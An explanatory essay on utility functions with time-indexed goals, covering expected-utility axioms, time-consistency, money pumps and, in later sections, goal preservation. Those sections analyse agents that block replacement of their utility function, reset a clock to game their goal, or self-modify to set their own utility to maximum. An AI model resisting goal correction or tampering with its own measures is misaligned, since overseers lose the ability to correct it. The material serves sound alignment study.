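# Utility functions with time-indexed goals

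## What a utility function can depend on

An agent with a time-indexed goal values different things at different dates. It might want diamonds until the end of December and paperclips from January on. Diamonds and paperclips are stock examples from agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents mathematically. Whether one agent can want both without contradicting itself is a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. The answer depends on what the agent's preferences compare.

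### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable or more worth choosing. A ranking of options by preference doesn't show how much better one is than another. If someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, Bangkok could be nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to introduce lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, then Bangkok must get 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. That weighted average is the lottery's expected utility, and the rule that assigns the numbers is a utility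 function. The scale is arbitrary, so giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 would represent the same preferences.

Why should an agent rank lotteries by a weighted average at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a theorem that rests on four axioms about preference:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference is a judgement too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, contrast a person whom an apple and a banana would satisfy equally with a person who has no view on how they compare.
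- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade its way round the circle, pay a small fee for the last swap, and end up with what it started with, minus the fee. Such a series of trades is a money pump.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This can sound wrong when C is death, yet people do cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
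- Independence: mixing two options with the same third thing, at the same probability, does not change which is better. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. Below, an agent is "coherent" if some utility function represents its preferences in this way. The "if" direction of the theorem is important here because it means that ranking lotteries by the expected value of any function on outcomes satisfies all four axioms. Philosophers dispute some of the axioms, especially independence, but a goal that switches from diamonds to paperclips raises no special difficulty for any of them.

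The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. The agent-foundations researcher Demski begins his statement of the axioms with just "some set of outcomes". An outcome can be a holiday, the last position in a game of chess, or the entire course of the world. If the only outcomes are "a diamond" and "a paperclip", the preferences of the agent that makes diamonds in December and paperclips in January seem to conflict. If the outcomes are "a diamond in December", "a paperclip in January" and so on, its preferences are as compatible as wanting coffee in the morning and wine in the evening.

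Economists have included dates in outcomes since at least Frank Ramsey's work in 1928, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such outcomes "temporally-indexed bundles of goods". It also records the worry that if outcomes are described finely enough, any preference that seems to break an axiom can be made to satisfy it, so the axioms rule nothing out. The extreme version is the claim, repeated in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that every possible history of behaviour is coherent. One response is to restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Another is to treat expected utility as a way of organising a description of the agent, rather than as a test the agent could fail. Adding dates is a small change compared with the other redescriptions that are possible, but anyone who calls an agent coherent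 still needs to state what the outcomes are.

### Final states, running totals and whole histories

A state is the way the world is at one moment. A history is the whole sequence of states from beginning to end, optionally including the agent's actions. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) treat histories as the outcomes and ask which further axioms give the utility function a simpler form. Three forms of the utility function matter here.

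A utility function over final states looks only at where things end up:

U(h) = φ(final state of h)

Here φ is any rule that gives each state a number. Chess and freestyle swimming are their examples, since the manner of winning makes no difference to the result. An additive utility function gives every state a number and sums them:

U(h) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(sₙ)

An agent that scores one point per diamond per day has this form, and a diamond that lasts ten days earns it ten points. (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh attach the numbers to steps from one state to the next, which lets actions count as well.) The general form has no internal structure:

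U(h) = any number, chosen separately for each history h

Gymnastics and diving are closer to this, because how the athlete performs is the whole point.

The three kinds of utility function can rank the same histories differently. Suppose that over three days the stock of diamonds is 5, 5, 0 in one history and 0, 0, 6 in another. An agent that cares about the final state prefers the second history, by 6 to 0. An agent that adds up the days prefers the first, by 10 to 6. An agent that adds up the days but gives zero to any history in which the stock ever shrinks prefers the second, by 6 to 0. No sum of separate daily scores for the stock can express this last rule, because a day with no diamonds reduces the total to zero if it follows a day with five, but not if it comes at the start.

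Where does "diamonds until T, paperclips from T on" belong, with T as the switch date? It looks like a sum with two parts:

U(h) = (diamonds on each day before T, added up) + (paperclips on each day from T on, added up)

However, a time-indexed goal can violate an axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks possible futures that start from the same state. Additivity is a stronger requirement. Suppose T is day 3, and the description of a state lists the objects in the world but not the date. For a single day lived as day 1, the agent prefers a diamond to a paperclip. If two other days come first, the same day becomes day 3 and the agent prefers the paperclip, which violates memorylessness because the past has changed the ranking.

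For such cases, they suggest adding information about the past to the state, and here a clock is enough. Once the date is part of the state, "a diamond on day 1" and "a diamond on day 3" are different states with different scores, and the goal becomes an ordinary running total. A time-indexed goal therefore needs much less generality than a utility function over histories allows, because it depends on the date but not on the path that led there. A utility function over final states cannot express the goal unless the final state holds a record of December's diamonds.

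Bowling and colleagues reach a similar boundary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. They show that the four axioms alone allow a reward at every step, defined as the change in utility that the step brings about. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. In its simplest version, the agent does not care which of two equally likely histories has an extra step added at the start. An agent with a switch date and no clock does care, because the extra step moves everything after it a day closer to T, or past it.

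Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* compares two ways of modelling a series of decisions. One adds up the utility the agent gains at each stage, and the other assigns utility to the whole course. On the first, a chess player may gain utility from a novel position at move 23 as well as from the win at the end. Schwarz objects that the sum behaves strangely when a decision affects how many stages there will be. Eleven stages worth 1 each total more than a single stage worth 10, so a long and barely tolerable life beats a short and happy one. Subtracting 2 from every stage should be a harmless change of scale, but it reverses the ranking, since the totals become −11 and 8. Averaging does no better, because it ranks a long life at −10 per stage above a single stage at −11.

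His alternative is to assign a utility to the entire sequence of stages, without assuming that it is a sum of contributions from each. That seems right as an account of what preferences can be, and it still allows sums for agents whose preferences happen to be additive. The problem with the zero point also disappears when the number of stages is fixed, because moving the zero point then changes every history's total by the same amount. A sum therefore avoids this problem for an agent that runs for a set number of days and wants diamonds on some and paperclips on others, but the problem returns if the agent can extend its run or cut it short.

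Schwarz points out that an agent's preferences can change partway through a sequence. If the utility of the sequence measures how much the agent prefers it, we need to say which preferences count. Schwarz says they are the ones the agent has at the first choice, and that the agent should treat its later selves as it would treat other agents.

### Dated, replaced and now-relative goals

In everyday speech, "it wants diamonds now and paperclips later" can describe three quite different agents. They differ in whether the utility function itself depends on when the agent is choosing.

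| Goal | Utility function in use when the agent chooses on day n | How the agent would describe itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time-indexed | The same U on every day; U counts diamonds before T and paperclips from T on | "I want diamonds in December and paperclips in January, and in January I will still want exactly that." |
| Replaced | Before T, a function that counts diamonds on all days; from T on, a function that counts paperclips on all days | "I want diamonds, next January's as much as today's, but from January I will be working for paperclips." |
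| Now-relative | A function that weights each day by its distance from day n | "I care most about whatever is close, so a diamond on 10 January means little to me today and will mean a lot when the day comes." |

Asking each agent the same question on two dates can tell some of them apart. One such question, asked on 1 December and again on 10 January, is whether the days after 10 January should go to diamonds or to paperclips. The agent with the time-indexed goal answers "paperclips" both times, while the agent whose goal is replaced answers "diamonds" in December and "paperclips" in January. The now-relative agent needs a different question, such as whether it prefers one diamond on 10 January or two on 11 January. If it gives weight 1 to the present day and 0.4 to every later day, then on 1 December it values the one diamond at 0.4 and the two at 0.8, so it chooses to wait for two. On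 10 January the values are 1 and 0.8, so it takes the one.

The property at issue is time-consistency: when the moment comes, the agent still prefers the plan that it preferred earlier, unless it has learned something new. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) includes it as an axiom separate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern four, under which today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's, and a procrastinator breaks it. It has to be separate. On any single day, the agent with a replaced goal and the now-relative agent each have a perfectly good utility function and satisfy all four of the original axioms. Their trouble lies between one day and another. (Some now-relative weights do no harm: if they fall by the same fraction every day, the ranking of plans stays put.)

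A time-consistent agent's utility can depend on its whole past, as well as on dates. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a consumer with habits. Consuming more today can raise the habit stock, which changes the utility of the same consumption tomorrow. The framework still includes an axiom under which the decision-maker always agrees with his future self.

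One fixed utility function can therefore represent a time-indexed goal if the outcomes are dated states or histories, and the theorem applies. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *one weird trick to turn maximisers into minimisers* says that a similar agent will have wanted the later arrangement "from the very beginning". Observation may not distinguish an agent with a time-indexed goal from an agent whose goal is replaced. Both can make diamonds all December and paperclips all January, and their behavior differs only where a choice made in one month affects the other.

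### What "consequentialist" covers

In agent foundations, a consequentialist agent picks its actions by their predicted results. The term does not refer to the ethical theory of the same name, and such an agent can want something pointless or vile. A similar term is "goal-directed", which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

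Writers disagree about what an action's results include. On the narrow usage, they are the states of the world that come after the action, regardless of how the agent brought them about. On the wide usage, they are whole histories, including the agent's own actions. Both usages have a place in the formal literature. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reserve "goal-seeking" for agents that care only about the final state, while Bowling and colleagues define goals in general as preferences over histories of observations and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the description of every outcome of an act can include the fact that the act involves lying. On the wide usage, then, an agent that refuses to lie whatever happens afterwards can still count as choosing by outcomes.

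The agent that wants diamonds and then paperclips is consequentialist on both usages, if "later states" means all future states, not just the last one. An agent that cares only about the pattern of its own movements is consequentialist only on the wide usage.

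## Diamonds until a set date, paperclips afterwards

Write D for the number of diamonds the agent makes before the switch date T, and P for the number of paperclips it makes from T on. The goal is then

U(h) = D + k × P

where h is a history and k is an exchange rate, the number of early diamonds that one late paperclip is worth. Early paperclips and late diamonds score nothing.

The everyday wording, "diamonds until T, then paperclips", leaves out k, the value of a paperclip relative to a diamond. Although only one kind of item counts on any given day, the agent needs k whenever its actions before T affect how many paperclips it can make later. Suppose one plan yields 4 diamonds and 15 paperclips, and another yields 5 diamonds and 12 paperclips. Without k the agent cannot rank the two plans, which violates completeness. If k is 1, it prefers the first plan, by 19 to 17. If k is 0.2, it prefers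 the second, by 7.4 to 7. No fact about diamonds or paperclips makes either value of k correct, because k is part of what the agent wants. The same everyday wording can therefore describe agents with different goals.

An agent could put diamonds absolutely first and use paperclips only to break ties, but no utility function can represent its preferences once they include lotteries. Such an agent prefers 5 diamonds to 4 diamonds and 15 paperclips, and prefers either to 4 diamonds alone. These preferences violate continuity, because a lottery between 4 and 5 diamonds is better than the middle option if it gives any chance of the fifth diamond, however slight, and worse if it gives none. It is less clear whether this makes the agent irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend the axioms of expected utility by showing how agents who violate them can lose money. He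 thinks his arguments for the other three axioms are compelling, but concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money-pump argument.

### Ten days and a factory

Suppose the agent runs for ten days and T falls after day 5. Diamonds count on days 1 to 5 and paperclips on days 6 to 10. Each day the agent either makes one item or spends the whole day building a factory. Once the factory stands, the agent can make three paperclips a day instead of one. Diamond output stays at one a day, and a second factory adds nothing. With k = 1, the totals are:

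| Day of building | Diamonds | Paperclips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Day 8 | 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 13 |
| Day 6 | 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 17 |
| Day 5 | 4 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 19 |

The best plan gives up a diamond while diamonds still count, to prepare for paperclips that do not count yet. A paperclip made on day 5 would be worth nothing to the agent, and yet it spends day 5 on a paperclip factory. It does so because U covers all ten days, and the agent already has this U on day 5. Building on day 5 instead of day 6 costs one diamond and gains a day of factory output, which is three paperclips. (An agent that will only come to want paperclips when its goal is replaced has no such reason to build.)

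Building on any earlier day also gives 19, so the agent is indifferent among days 1 to 5. A small risk that the factory burns down would favour building late, and a small risk of delays would favour building early.

The exchange rate k determines whether the agent prepares in advance. Building the factory on day 5 scores 4 + 15k and building it on day 6 scores 5 + 12k, so building early scores higher if k is above 1/3. Below that, the agent makes all five diamonds and starts on the factory on day 6. From day 6 on, k no longer matters as long as it is positive, because the remaining options differ only in how many paperclips they yield.

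### Why the agent keeps to its plan

A plan that looks best on day 1 might look worse on day 7. To check, we can use backward induction: find the best action on the last day, use that to find the best action on the day before, and so on back to the start. The state has to include the date, so here it consists of the day and whether the factory stands. With k = 1, the highest score the agent can still add from each morning on is:

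| Day | With a factory | Without a factory | Best action without a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | Make a paperclip |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | Build |
| 8 | 9 | 6 | Build |
| 7 | 12 | 9 | Build |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | Build |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | Build |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | Build or make a diamond |
| 3 | 18 | 17 | Build or make a diamond |
| 2 | 19 | 18 | Build or make a diamond |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | Build or make a diamond |

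Suppose the agent has no factory on day 5. If it makes a diamond, it adds 1 that day and starts day 6 still without a factory. It can then add 12 more, for a total of 13. If it builds a factory instead, it adds nothing that day but can add 15 from day 6 onward, so it builds the factory.

On day 7, whatever the agent has already made adds the same amount to the score of every remaining option, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The agent chooses using the row for day 7, just as it did on day 1 when it planned for day 7. Unless it has learned something new, it makes the choice it planned. The agent is therefore time-consistent, and it would be even if its goal changed every day, as long as the score was still a sum of dated amounts.

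*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2017) proves a more general version of this result in economics, for a consumer who spreads spending over a lifetime. The consumer's tastes can vary with the date of consumption without disrupting the plan, unless the relative weights of different consumption dates also depend on when the consumer is deciding. Under a time-indexed goal, an item's value depends on whether it appears before or after T, not on when the agent decides, so the agent keeps to its plan. Drouhin's proof assumes smooth functions, which excludes a sudden switch at T, but the ten-day table doesn't rely on that assumption.

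It is easy to confuse time-consistency with two other properties, which Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates from it. Preferences are stationary if delaying two options by the same amount never changes their ranking. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks options by how far away they are in the same way whatever today's date is. The diamond-then-paperclip agent has neither property:

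- On day 1 it prefers a diamond on day 3 to a paperclip on day 3. Delay both by five days and it prefers the paperclip, so its preferences are not stationary.
- On day 1 it prefers a diamond in two days' time to a paperclip in two days' time. On day 6 it prefers the paperclip, so its preferences are not time-invariant.
- On day 1 and on day 6 alike, it prefers a paperclip on day 8 to a diamond on day 8, as time-consistency requires.

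Halevy proves that any two of the three properties imply the third, so a time-consistent agent that lacks one of the others must lack both. This combination doesn't seem to be rare in people. Halevy offered students a choice between money at one date and slightly more a week later, and repeated the question some weeks afterwards. More than half were time-consistent, and about a quarter of those did not make stationary choices.

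A failure of stationarity doesn't look like a fault either. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. If she had none yesterday and knows she will have some in nine days, she can reasonably want wine today and no wine in ten days, without disagreeing with her future self about either day.

Rewards that depend on the date are routine in reinforcement learning. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let both the rewards and the behaviour of the environment change over time, and define a policy as a collection of smaller policies, one for each time step. The best action in the same state can then differ from one step to the next. They use "time-consistent" for a single unchanging policy that stays optimal. The agent here would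 not be time-consistent in that sense, although it never departs from its plan. Even a constant goal can produce such changes when time is limited. On day 10 the agent without a factory stops wanting to build one because it would come too late. As *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, the best decision rule in a problem with a fixed number of steps generally varies with the step.

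An alternative is to include the time in the state, which turns the problem back into one with unchanging rules, as *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out. Leaving the time out can lower the agent's score. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains cannot distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. In the ten-day world, an agent that sees only whether the factory stands has to follow the same rule every day. If it does not randomise, its best policy is to build at once and make paperclips from then on. The paperclips from days 2 to 5 are wasted, and it scores 15 instead of 19. Chen and Allen found a similar failure in a small simulated grid whose rules change over time. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, did not find the best policy, but versions that track the date did.

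### Making things and having them

The formula counts the items the agent makes. But "it wants diamonds until T" could equally mean that the agent wants diamonds to exist until T, which would lead to a very different plan.

Suppose each diamond in existence earns one point on each of days 1 to 5, and each paperclip in existence earns one point on each of days 6 to 10. Items last, and they count from the day the agent makes them. A diamond made on day 2 earns 4 points, while a paperclip made that day earns 5, all of them after day 5. With a factory, the agent can make three paperclips on day 2, worth 15 points against the diamond's 4. The best plan is to build the factory on day 1 and make paperclips every day after that. Paperclips made on days 2 to 5 earn 60 points and those made on days 6 to 10 earn 45, for a total of 105. The agent therefore makes no diamonds, even though they earn points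 for the first five days.

Counting the items an agent makes and counting the items that exist would again amount to the same goal if every item crumbled at the end of the day. If items last, the two goals lead an agent to treat finished items differently. An agent that counts what it makes doesn't mind if someone steals its diamonds, and if wire runs short it can straighten its paperclips and bend them again to raise its count. An agent that counts what exists would guard its diamonds until the end of day 5 and have no use for them on day 6.

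### The money-pump test

A trader seems able to exploit an agent that wants diamonds until a set date and paperclips afterwards. The trader could sell the agent a diamond before that date, buy it back afterwards, and charge a fee each time.

Under Gustafsson's strict standard for a money pump, the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, and it must know the whole series of offers in advance. In his version of the circular trades, an academic pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts and ends up back with the original contract, A, but $60 poorer.

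To test the time-indexed agent in the same way, we assume it cares about holding objects, since trades would matter little to an agent that counts only what it makes. It earns one point for each day it holds a diamond on days 1 to 5, and one for each day it holds a paperclip on days 6 to 10. It starts with a paperclip and makes nothing. On the morning of day 1, a trader offers to swap the paperclip for a diamond, for a fee that lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points. On the morning of day 6, the trader offers to swap back for the same fee.

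If the agent refuses both swaps, it scores 5. If it accepts both, it scores 5 + 5 − 0.2 = 9.8. The two fees gave it a diamond for five days, which it valued at 5 points and could not have had for free. As with the dean, someone who looked only at the first morning and the last evening would miss this, and would see only that the agent had the same paperclip and had paid two fees.

A trader without competitors could charge much more on day 6, up to almost 5 points, because the agent gets nothing from the remaining days without a paperclip. If the agent knows this beforehand, it accepts the first swap only if the two fees add up to less than 5. If it doesn't know, it can end up worse off than if it had never traded. Suppose it pays 1 point on day 1, expecting a small fee later, and then faces a fee of 4.9. It pays and ends up with 4.1 points instead of 5. Gustafsson would not count this against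 the agent's preferences, because being exploited by someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality.

Putting dates on outcomes does not protect every agent from money pumps, however. Consider a different agent that, for day 8, prefers a paperclip to a diamond, a diamond to a button, and a button to a paperclip. It holds a voucher for a paperclip on day 8. Against a series of swaps like the dean's, foresight would save it: it would see where the trades were heading and stop at the button. But Gustafsson describes a scheme that works against agents with foresight. The trader announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

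1. Keep the paperclip voucher, but pay a small fee.
2. Swap it for a diamond voucher.
3. Swap it for a button voucher.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take the button. So at the second offer, it would choose a diamond over a button. At the first offer, it therefore pays a small fee for a paperclip rather than end up with a diamond. It could have kept the paperclip for free by refusing all three offers.

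The two-era formula cannot produce such a cycle of preferences for any value of k. On day 8, a paperclip is worth k and diamonds and buttons are worth 0, and numbers can't be arranged so that each is higher than the next and the last is higher than the first.

### Does the jump at T break the axioms?

At midnight after day 5, the value of making a paperclip jumps from 0 to k. This jump is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns changes in the probabilities of outcomes rather than changes over time.

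However, the continuity axiom is about probabilities, not time. Let k be 2, and consider a paperclip on day 6 (2 points), a diamond on day 5 (1 point) and a paperclip on day 5 (0 points). An even chance of either paperclip has an expected score of 1, the same as the diamond ranked between them, which is all that continuity requires. None of the four axioms refers to how close outcomes are in time, so outcomes a second apart don't need to have similar utilities.

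A more serious worry is that describing outcomes finely enough can excuse any preference. If dates may separate outcomes, the academic who paid the dean could claim that "contract A when I could have kept it for free" is also a separate outcome, and worth the $60. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires indifference between the two versions of contract A.

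Under this rule, the diamond case depends entirely on whether an agent may care about dates, which the axioms don't settle. Caring about a date is easy to defend when something else depends on it, as when a cake is needed for a wedding. It is harder to defend when the days differ only in their date, but calling such a preference arbitrary criticizes what the agent wants, and the axioms only concern whether its preferences are consistent with each other.

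### What fixes the date

An agent learns the date from evidence and can be unsure of it. Suppose k is 1, the agent's factory can make either one diamond or three paperclips, and the agent thinks T has not passed yet with probability q. The expected score is q for making the diamond and 3(1 − q) for making the paperclips, so the agent makes the diamond only if q is above 3/4. Although the utility function switches exactly at T, an uncertain agent can therefore switch from diamonds to paperclips somewhat earlier or later.

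T could refer to a physical fact, such as five days having passed since the start, or to a reading, such as a wall clock showing day 6. The two goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the clock is right and nobody tampers with it.

Now suppose the agent can reset the clock without losing any production time, while the run still ends after ten real days. If the goal refers to the clock and k is 1, the agent builds the factory on day 1, sets the clock forward to day 6, and makes three paperclips on each of the remaining nine days, scoring 27 instead of 19. If k is 0.2, it stops the clock before day 6 and makes ten diamonds, scoring 10 instead of 7.4. If the goal refers to the physical date, the agent gains nothing by resetting the clock. It also has a reason to keep the clock accurate, since a diamond made by mistake on day 6 scores nothing and takes a day it could have spent making paperclips.

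Both agents are coherent. Resetting the clock serves the second agent's goal because its utility function depends on the clock's reading, though whoever wrote the goal probably meant the calendar date. In *one weird trick to turn maximisers into minimisers*, the switch depends on a random event outside the agent's control, perhaps a cosmic one. This would rule out such interference, but the event may take more bits to describe than a day number. A nearby physical event might not prevent it. If diamonds count until the river freezes, an agent that wants more time for diamonds can heat the river.

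## An agent that knows its goal will be replaced

The LessWrong post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* presents a puzzle about terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake and not as a means to something else. An agent wants to produce cups, but knows that from New Year's Eve it will want to produce paperclips instead. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory, and the puzzle is when it will start.

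The post's author thinks the agent should start the factory now. The argument relies on defining intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards a small target of desired outcomes. The agent knows that from 1 January the desired outcome will be as many paperclips as possible, so an intelligent agent would prepare for it. The author offers this as a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, because the agent's intelligence and its present goal seem to conflict.

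Commenters interpret the puzzle in incompatible ways. One gives the agent a single unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". That is a time-indexed goal, and an agent that has it should start the factory early enough to be ready. Another suggests treating the case as two agents, with a cup-lover replaced by a paperclip-lover at the new year. The cup-lover would sacrifice paperclip capacity for a few more cups before then. Another reply is that the question is ill-posed, because an agent with one goal would ignore paperclips until January and an agent with another would prepare for them.

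The terminal goal changes in the puzzle, so the reading with two agents fits best, and the cup-lover has no reason to prepare. But it has no reason to avoid preparing either. As the author points out, the agent doesn't hate paperclips before New Year's Eve, and afterwards it will be glad to have some. A commenter answers that this is better only from the future perspective. Both are right, because in the puzzle starting the factory doesn't reduce the number of cups, so an agent that counts only cups is indifferent about when to start. To find out which goal guides the agent, we need a case in which preparing for the later goal sets back the earlier one.

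### Nine diamonds or five

In the ten-day world, the agent makes no diamond on a day it spends building the factory. Let u₁ be the number of diamonds made over all ten days, and u₂ the number of paperclips made over the same ten days. The agent acts according to u₁ on days 1 to 5 and u₂ from day 6 onward, and it knows this from the start.

The agent makes diamonds through day 5, because the paperclips that an early factory would add have no value under u₁. On day 6 it wants paperclips, so it builds the factory and makes three a day for the remaining four days. It ends with 5 diamonds and 12 paperclips, while the time-indexed agent with k = 1 ends with 4 and 15.

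These totals alone don't show that the agent's goal changed, because a time-indexed agent with k below 1/3 also makes five diamonds and waits until day 6 to build. The two agents behave differently if they can interfere with the change. Suppose that one day's work before day 6 would block the replacement and leave u₁ in force to the end. The agent facing replacement could then make nine diamonds instead of five, so under u₁ it blocks the replacement. It would use up to four days to do so, since it could still make six diamonds. If the replacement will happen only with probability p, the agent expects 10 − 5p diamonds without blocking, so using one day for prevention is worthwhile when p is above 1/5.

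Suppose the time-indexed agent can also spend one day's work to make sure that it goes on making diamonds after day 5. If it does, it would make at most four diamonds that count, and any it made from day 6 on would be worth nothing to it. If it declines, it can score at least 5 + 12k. It therefore declines for every positive k, and would do so even if the procedure took no time.

The time-indexed agent has no motive to resist the arrival of T, but it does have reason to resist other changes to its goal. If someone planned to make it want only diamonds from day 6 on, and it could prevent this in one day, then with k = 1 it would do so. It would make three diamonds, build the factory and make 15 paperclips, for a score of 18 instead of 5.

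An agent that can't stop its goal from being replaced may still change its plans because of the replacement. A commenter on Heinisch's LessWrong post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes a two-move game. The agent picks A or B, its utility function changes, and it picks A or B again.

| Two moves | Score by the original function | Score by the later function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
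| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

The agent would prefer to play A twice. But if it plays A first, its later self will play B, and the result is worth −1 under the original utility function. So it plays B first, expecting its later self to play B again, and gets 1. It would play the same way against a different person whose preferences it knew.

### The argument for goal preservation

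A general argument explains why the agent might block the replacement. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects advanced AI systems to tend to protect their utility functions from modification. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also work towards it, so an agent that understands this has a reason to keep them doing so.

In the standard illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi currently doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he knows he would go on to murder people if he took the pill, so he refuses. Caring about the victims is enough for him to reach this decision, even if he has no special attachment to his present character.

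A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it when free to rewrite itself or build a successor. Wanting only paperclips is arguably reflectively stable, because a paperclip maximiser would build only other paperclip maximisers. Being content with a good-enough result may not be stable, because an agent with this feature could approve of a successor that maximises, since the successor's results would also be good enough.

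Omohundro claims that almost all systems will resist changes to their goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also describes systems that would accept a change. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a modification that keeps some of its goals rather than be destroyed. In each case the system judges the offer by its current goals, and accepts because refusing would serve them worse.

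One participant in the cups discussion disagrees with the general argument, claiming that an agent resists a change only if its terminal goal is "X, and in addition prevent this from ever being changed". The ten-day agent is a counterexample. Its function u₁ contains no clause about preserving u₁, but it counts diamonds on days 6 to 10, which the agent would lose if u₁ were replaced.

Southan, Ward and Semler make a more careful objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They deny that instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking suitable means to one's ends, requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has that goal to fail at pursuing, so changing goals needn't be instrumentally irrational. That seems right about the moment of change. But the ten-day agent decides whether to block the replacement on or before day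 5, while it still wants diamonds, and doing nothing is four diamonds worse by the utility function it has then.

The objection is stronger against goals that don't concern the future. Suppose each day the agent cares only about diamonds made that day. It won't give up a diamond today to save five later ones, so it lets its goal be replaced. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, describes the opposite kind of goal, which adds up the value of all later states as judged by the agent's current values. The commenter thinks AI systems may well have such goals, partly because humans roughly do. The argument for goal preservation therefore needs a premise about what the agent wants, in addition to the premise that it is rational.

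### Whose utility function judges the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed the argument mathematically and looked for the conditions under which it fails. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and can also choose a new utility function or a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) for the next step. Each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a score's weight by a factor γ, also between 0 and 1.

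The model leaves open how such an agent should value a plan, and Everitt and colleagues compare three answers:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores every future step by its present utility function, and predicts its future actions as if its present policy would choose them all.
- A realistic agent also scores every step by its present utility function, but it predicts that its modified self will choose the later actions.

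The hedonistic agent provably does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score of 1. Its plan is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any plan can be worth. An example is a chess program that communicates through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens, and after that it has no need to win at chess. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score.

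The theorem for ignorant agents compares two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ in a single self-modification. The ignorant agent gives them equal value because it ignores how the modification will affect what it does next. It has no incentive to change itself, but nothing stops it from doing so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits.

The realistic agent is safe in a limited sense. If its initial policy is optimal, every policy it changes into will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It may rewrite itself to compute faster, but not to pursue a different goal. The chess program would not run the command that sets its utility to 1, because its later self would be worse at winning. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result doesn't require the utility function to penalize self-modification.

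The proof requires that the agent's beliefs and original utility function not depend on which modifications it has made, and that the agent know what each modification would do. The guarantee covers only histories that can arise if the agent follows its policy, so a modified version might act badly in a situation the agent would never bring about.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had proved an earlier version of this result. Its agent also chooses its next policy along with each action, and will never change its policy if three conditions hold: the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation, but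 the original policy already picks the best option after every observation. Everitt and colleagues dropped the strict improvement condition, so their agent may break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes. They add that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because an agent that sees no difference between changing its policy and keeping it will keep it if it requires a strict improvement to change.

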